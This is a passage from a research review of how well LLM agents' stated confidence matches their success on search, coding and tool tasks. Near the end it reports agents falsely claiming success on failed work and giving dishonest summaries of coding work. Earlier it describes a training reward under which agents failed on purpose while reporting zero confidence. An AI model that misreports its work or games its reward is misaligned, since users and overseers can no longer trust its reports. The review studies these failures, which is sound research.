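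The size of the drop depends on attempts being independent. If a model repeats the same confident mistake on every attempt, most such mistakes pass the confidence check on the first attempt, and accuracy falls less on later attempts.

Returning the most confident of ten rejected answers adds another bias, because regression to the mean affects high scores as well as low ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how large this kind of bias can be when a system accepts only changes that appear to help. Suppose a change makes a system one point worse, and the measurement is unbiased, with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. The change will appear to be an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement overstates its effect by about 1.5 points on average.

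### Measuring calibration on the answers that users receive

Ou and colleagues report total accuracy at each attempt limit, but calibration only for single attempts. They don't report how often accepted answers were right on each attempt, or how well confidence matched accuracy in the answers the loop returned. Their threshold has the same limitation, because they chose it using first attempts and applied it to all ten.

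Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured a closely related effect on real data. A 9-billion-parameter model rated other models' responses. Individual responses that it rated with 80% to 90% confidence were right 92% of the time. When it picked the best of 32 responses, winners in the same confidence range were right only 78% of the time. In all 126 runs, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the number of candidates grew.

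Zhuang and colleagues also tested a rule closer to a second attempt, in which a model reasons at length only if its immediate answer has low confidence. For 11 of 12 models, this rule was associated with lower accuracy at the same stated confidence. The direction of this difference varied by task, because low initial confidence can also occur on questions where extra reasoning helps a lot.

Thresholds chosen on individual responses also became less reliable when applied to the best of 16 responses. The researchers had chosen them to keep errors among accepted answers below 5%, but errors exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations of models. When they chose the thresholds on selected responses instead, errors stayed at or below 5% in every combination.

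They then recalibrated the confidence of each selected answer using its original confidence, the number of candidates and the candidates' average score. Across 184 settings, this reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy from 20.5 points to 2.7. But on unfamiliar datasets, confidence was still up to 6.1 points too high. A restarting agent could use the attempt number in the same way. In the invented example, it would report 60% for an answer accepted on the first attempt and about 42% for one accepted on the third.

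*Certified by Abstention* (2026) also set thresholds on selected answers, using small calibration sets. This restored the guaranteed limit on errors, but with 32 candidates, the thresholds accepted on average no more than 0.5% of answers in three of the four main settings.

Better calibration on single attempts would not remove the need for these checks. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), training that rewarded calibration reduced search agents' ECE by up to 68%. But Zhuang and colleagues found that selection made confidence too high even after they had calibrated individual responses. Replacing stated confidence with another check doesn't avoid the problem either. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) restarts from a blank context but uses the agent's own model and some fixed rules to check each candidate answer. If this check sometimes accepts wrong answers, repeated attempts give wrong answers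 more chances to pass.

None of these later studies reports calibration by attempt number for a restarting web agent. The closest example is *SanSi* (2026), a model that passes its internal state through the same layers up to eight times and can answer after each pass. ECE was lowest after the third pass and then rose, as confidence grew faster than accuracy, though the ranking of right answers above wrong ones kept improving through the eighth pass. These passes are not fresh attempts, but the results show that measuring only the final output can fail to reveal when calibration starts to get worse.

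The missing measurement would be easy to make for blank restarts, because the attempts don't affect one another. Researchers can record ten attempts per question and calculate afterwards which answer any threshold would have accepted, and on which attempt. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) uses this kind of replay to compare raw and recalibrated confidence on identical searches. Ou and colleagues already had ten answers per question, each with a confidence score, for their weighted vote. Restarts that carry over a summary or a list of forbidden answers would require new runs, because each attempt depends on the ones before it.

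## Agents judging their own coding and tool work

An agent's code either passes a hidden set of tests or fails, which makes software a convenient place to check the agent's confidence. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote a working patch, or change to the code, for 35 of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro for 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 27.

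### What each assessor could see

The estimates came from separate calls to the same model that wrote the patch. Before the work, the assessor had the task description and could read the project's files and history. During the work, it received the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, a reviewer received the task, the patch and the files with the patch applied. Another reviewer received the same material and was told to look for flaws before giving a number. All had read-only access, so none could run the tests.

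| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average estimate** | | | |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **ECE** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Standard review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
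| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Standard review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Average confidence is far too high in every case. Gemini's was 99% before the work, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. The best Brier score in these nine cells was 0.26, from Claude's bug search. Reporting Claude's overall success rate for every task would have scored better, at 0.20.

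### Whether less information really helped

For all three models, the estimate made before the work separated successes from failures better than the standard review did, but the differences are small and the intervals are wide. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. The preprint's abstract describes the differences as "not always significant", but none of the individual differences was significant. Kaddour and colleagues omit that caveat from the abstract listed by the ICLR conference.

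They point out that all three models moved in the same direction. If each direction were equally likely, all three would favor the earlier estimate one time in eight. The models also shared the same tasks, so they are not three independent tests. Because intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size, cutting GPT's margin from about 0.12 to 0.03 would take about 1,600 tasks.

If the pattern is real, it is puzzling, because an ideal reasoner can always ignore information that doesn't help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers who see a patch focus on whether the code looks plausible rather than on how hard the task is. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, finding the exact name of an internal option. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%,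 but the patch failed.

A plausible patch is weak evidence when a model writes plausible patches whether or not it has solved the problem. Suppose 95% of right patches look fine to the reviewer and so do 85% of wrong ones. With a 35% success rate, a patch that looks fine should raise confidence only to

(0.35 × 0.95) / (0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.85) = 0.33 / 0.89 = 0.38.

A reviewer that raises its estimate to 80% for every such patch also loses any information it had about the task's difficulty, which would lower its AUROC.

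The patch was probably of some use. Taking the higher of the before and after estimates gave GPT an AUROC of 0.68 and Claude 0.65, their best scores in the study, but also their worst ECE, 0.44 and 0.46. With these sample sizes, the gain in AUROC could also be due to chance.

### Doubts partway through

The agents' confidence estimates fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The doubt was uninformative, since average confidence in successful runs stayed within five points of that in failed runs. Claude's confidence fell more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38).

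These falling estimates produced some of the lowest calibration errors in the study. GPT's ECE was 0.19 three-quarters of the way through, and Claude's was 0.19 at the halfway point, both lower than after the bug search. Looking for bugs therefore gave the best calibration only among the estimates made before and after the work. Claude's error was low at the halfway point because its average estimate was close to its actual success rate as it fell, but its AUROC there was 0.52, close to chance.

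### Whether the bug search adds information

Asking for bugs lowered ECE for every model compared with the standard review. It also cut the share of failed patches given a 70% or higher chance of success from 72% to 45%. One failed patch to a library catalogue added a new field to a list. The standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that another function would still drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

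When success is rare, however, anything that lowers the estimates improves ECE. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the bug search lowered confidence in patches that passed and in patches that failed:

| | Drop on patches that passed | Drop on patches that failed | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
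| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the bug search lowered every number by about the same amount and did not improve the ranking. For Gemini and Claude it may have added information, but neither result is statistically secure. The bug search took 23.4 steps per patch, against 12.7 for the standard review, and cost more than twice as much. Some of the benefit may come from reading more code, which a standard reviewer with the same budget could also do.

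A developer with past results can lower the confidence estimates without a bug search. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, reduced the ECE of GPT's standard reviews to 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the fitted curve must assign nearly every patch a probability close to the 35% average success rate. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same limit on two other sets of programming tasks. Recalibration cut the Brier score substantially, but the new probabilities were hardly better than using the overall pass rate for every task.

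### Reviewing a patch in a new conversation

A model's preference for its own work doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of passing and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Kaddour and colleagues read this as self-preference in GPT and the reverse in Gemini. A simpler reading is that both models judged GPT's patches to be better. GPT's patches also passed more often in the full set.

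Their reviewers all saw the patch in a fresh prompt, but many coding agents review their work in the conversation where they wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared the two arrangements on patches for SWE-bench, an earlier set of tasks from public code projects. When models rated patches in a new context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. GPT-5 raised its ratings mostly for wrong patches, which is why they became less reliable at ranking correct patches above wrong ones.

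An AUROC of 0.99 is far above any result on SWE-bench Pro. Khullar and colleagues gave the models the relevant files and asked for a patch in one step, which may have made good and bad patches easier to tell apart. The position of the patch mattered much more than a label. Telling the model that it had written the patch had very little effect, whereas in the latitude experiment, a label naming another model removed the bias. Moving the review into a new conversation takes little effort, but Kaddour and colleagues' results show that a lot of overconfidence remains.

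### Estimates after every tool call

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) had agents update their estimates of success as they worked. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls on each of 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. After every call, the agent estimated the probability that it would fix the problem, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its patch. The agents were told that they would be evaluated on the accuracy of these estimates, not on solving the task.

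Barkan and colleagues expected the agents' estimates to improve as they learned more about each problem. They tested ten models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and all ten were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning ranked their successes above their failures significantly better after submission than after the first tool call. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning didn't show the steady improvement of the other OpenAI models. In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value, because they quickly became confident on tasks they would solve and then slowly became confident on the rest. Several recovered when asked to reflect on the finished patch. They received no new evidence at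 that point, so the recovery counts in favor of reflection, at least for ranking.

The slow rise in confidence during failing runs looks like entrenchment, but the agents were also reading files and running code, and some of what they saw may have been encouraging. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell when it watched a run from outside in the SWE-bench Pro experiment, but the two results involve different models, tasks and prompts. Having the same model rate the same runs as participant and as observer would show whether taking part causes the difference.

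### Whether decisions follow the estimates

In a separate experiment on decisions, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row for short Python tasks. Each contract paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for code that failed. Half the contracts were for tasks the models could solve. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with all earlier contracts and outcomes still in its context.

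A contract is worth taking on average if the chance of success is above 50%. The models mostly acted as if they accepted a contract only when their estimated chance of success passed a threshold, though they were risk-averse and often set it above 50%. They chose poorly because they overestimated their chances. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

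Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but the test was lenient. The models wrote the estimate and the decision on the same line, so the estimate was already in the context when they chose. The researchers also inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions they were judging. Nobody has checked whether agents on long software tasks stop, ask for help or rerun their tests when their estimate drops.

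### Search and code execution

The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, compares search with running code. Its pilot study tested three versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without a tool, one with a tool and a prompt explaining it, and one trained to use the tool with reinforcement learning. The researchers measured average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so differences in accuracy can't explain differences in confidence.

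| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search increased the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while Python reduced it. But even with Python, confidence in wrong mathematics answers fell only to about 0.88, which is where confidence in wrong factual answers had started. "Grounded" is a strong word for a model that is still so confident in its wrong answers.

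The pilot also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because every search question was about facts and every Python question was mathematics. The search apparently didn't use the live web, since the trained version's accuracy on both factual sets is identical to the figures from a later test that used a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The explanation in *The Confidence Dichotomy* is still persuasive. A program can crash or print an impossible value, which tells the agent that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can pass for support. The effect of this difference on confidence can be calculated. Suppose an agent's answers are right 35% of the time, and it checks them either by reading or by running a test:

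| | Reading | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass the check | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that pass the check | 85% | 50% |
| Justified confidence after a pass | 38% | 51% |
| Justified confidence after a failure | 15% | 5% |
| Answers that fail the check | 12% | 34% |

These rates are invented, but they show why it matters how often a check catches a wrong answer. Reading rarely gives the agent a reason to lower its confidence, so an agent that treats each pass as evidence that it is right becomes more and more confident. In this example, a test catches half of the errors.

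This difference doesn't follow the type of tool exactly. If the agent writes a lenient test that 85% of wrong answers pass, the test is no more useful than reading. Barkan's agents could run code throughout and remained overconfident. Agents can also use text to refute an answer when the question has many specific clues. On such questions, the web agents that Li and colleagues studied separated right from wrong answers far better at the end than the reviewers on SWE-bench Pro. Once an agent had settled on its last line of search, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps.

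### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Since prompting did not fix the overconfidence of search agents, the same researchers trained it away. Their reward for an answer with stated confidence *q* is

*R* = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − *q*)²) if the answer is right,

*R* = −β₂ × *q*² if it is wrong,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. With both weights at 1, a right answer earns 1.99 at 90% confidence and 1 at zero confidence. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% and 0 at zero. The least confident right answer therefore always beats the most modest wrong one.

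The reward favors honest confidence only if the weights are equal. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the confidence with the highest expected reward is

*q* = β₁*p* / (β₁*p* + β₂(1 − *p*)),

which equals *p* when β₁ = β₂. If β₁ were twice β₂, an agent with an even chance of being right would do best to report 67%.

The gap in reward between right and wrong answers discourages an agent from failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated. An older reward gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Under that rule, an honest agent with a 20% chance of being right expects a reward of 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. It can get zero by writing anything and reporting zero confidence, so it has little reason to try. With the new reward and equal weights of 1, trying is worth 0.24. The older reward did lead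 to deliberate failure in training. On SimpleQA Verified, a filtered subset of SimpleQA, the 3-billion-parameter agent reached an ECE of 0.027 and an AUROC of 0.983, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.2%.

The next table compares ordinary search training with training on the new reward.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 29.2% | 0.699 → 0.286 | 0.599 → 0.688 |
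| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 54.8% → 56.8% | 0.424 → 0.326 | 0.551 → 0.641 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 46.6% → 45.9% | 0.408 → 0.269 | 0.671 → 0.740 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA Verified | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA Verified | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA Verified | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

The higher AUROC is the best evidence that training did more than lower the confidence scores. Training used Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the SimpleQA results also show some transfer to unfamiliar questions.

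The trained agents may still only be labeling answers as good or bad, not stating graded probabilities. The 3-billion-parameter agent's ECE and Brier score are almost identical on every set (0.192 and 0.191 on SimpleQA Verified, for example), which happens when nearly all confidences are close to 0% or 100%. Such labels are useful, but they leave no middle range in which to set a threshold.

The improvement carried over to a commercial search service, with accuracy nearly unchanged. Training with the same reward also improved the calibration of a mathematics agent that runs Python. Its ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, where the agent remained badly overconfident. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

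### Training on the outcome of the whole run

That reward applies to a finished answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to predict at every step whether the current run would succeed. The agent attempted each household task in ALFWorld six times. The reward for each step was 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence at that step, measured against the outcome of the whole run. Smaller terms rewarded correct formatting and discouraged extreme values.

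Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did no worse at the tasks. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward, compared with a rise of 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for its formatting.

Hathidara also asked what the agent had learned to recognize. A high AUROC can come from recognizing hard tasks, from detecting that an attempt is going badly, or just from the step number, since long runs fail more often. In a test on recorded ALFWorld runs, a predictor given only the step number and the output length scored 0.79, better than the trained agent's 0.68. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

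This may be relevant to the SWE-bench Pro results. With one run per task, an assessor can get a decent AUROC by ranking tasks by difficulty, without looking at the patches. Testing assessors on several patches per task, some right and some wrong, would show whether they can judge the patches themselves.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes to predict success on Bash, SQL and Python tasks from agents' internal activations rather than their stated confidence. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, the probes predicted success better than measures based on the generated text.

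### Claims of success in 2026

Most coding agents say that the work is finished without ever stating a probability, and users take this statement as confidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared such claims with the actual state of the software. On AppWorld, agents that explicitly signal completion wrongly claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate was higher on easier tasks, because agents declared them done after little exploration. Language-model judges often missed these failures because they treated a confident closing message as a sign of success.

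In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one general coding agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 reported success on every task, while people who checked the results confirmed success on 57%. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have completed tasks when their own records showed otherwise. Better tools alone would not have helped there, because the evidence was already in those records.

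Fresh attempts don't reliably expose these errors either. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and solved the task in 44% of runs. Gemini submitted a patch in 70% of runs and solved the task in 50%, so about 71% of its submitted patches worked. Of GPT-5's failed runs, 68% were on tasks where all five attempts produced a patch and none passed, often because of the same misreading.

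Anthropic's own reports suggest that its newer models make fewer false claims. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, the system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Hill reports in *Claude Opus 4.8 catches four times more of its own coding mistakes* that Anthropic also describes Opus 4.8 as about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. Both figures measure candor about flaws, which doesn't guarantee calibration, since an agent could admit every flaw it notices and still be 90% sure of patches whose flaws it has missed.
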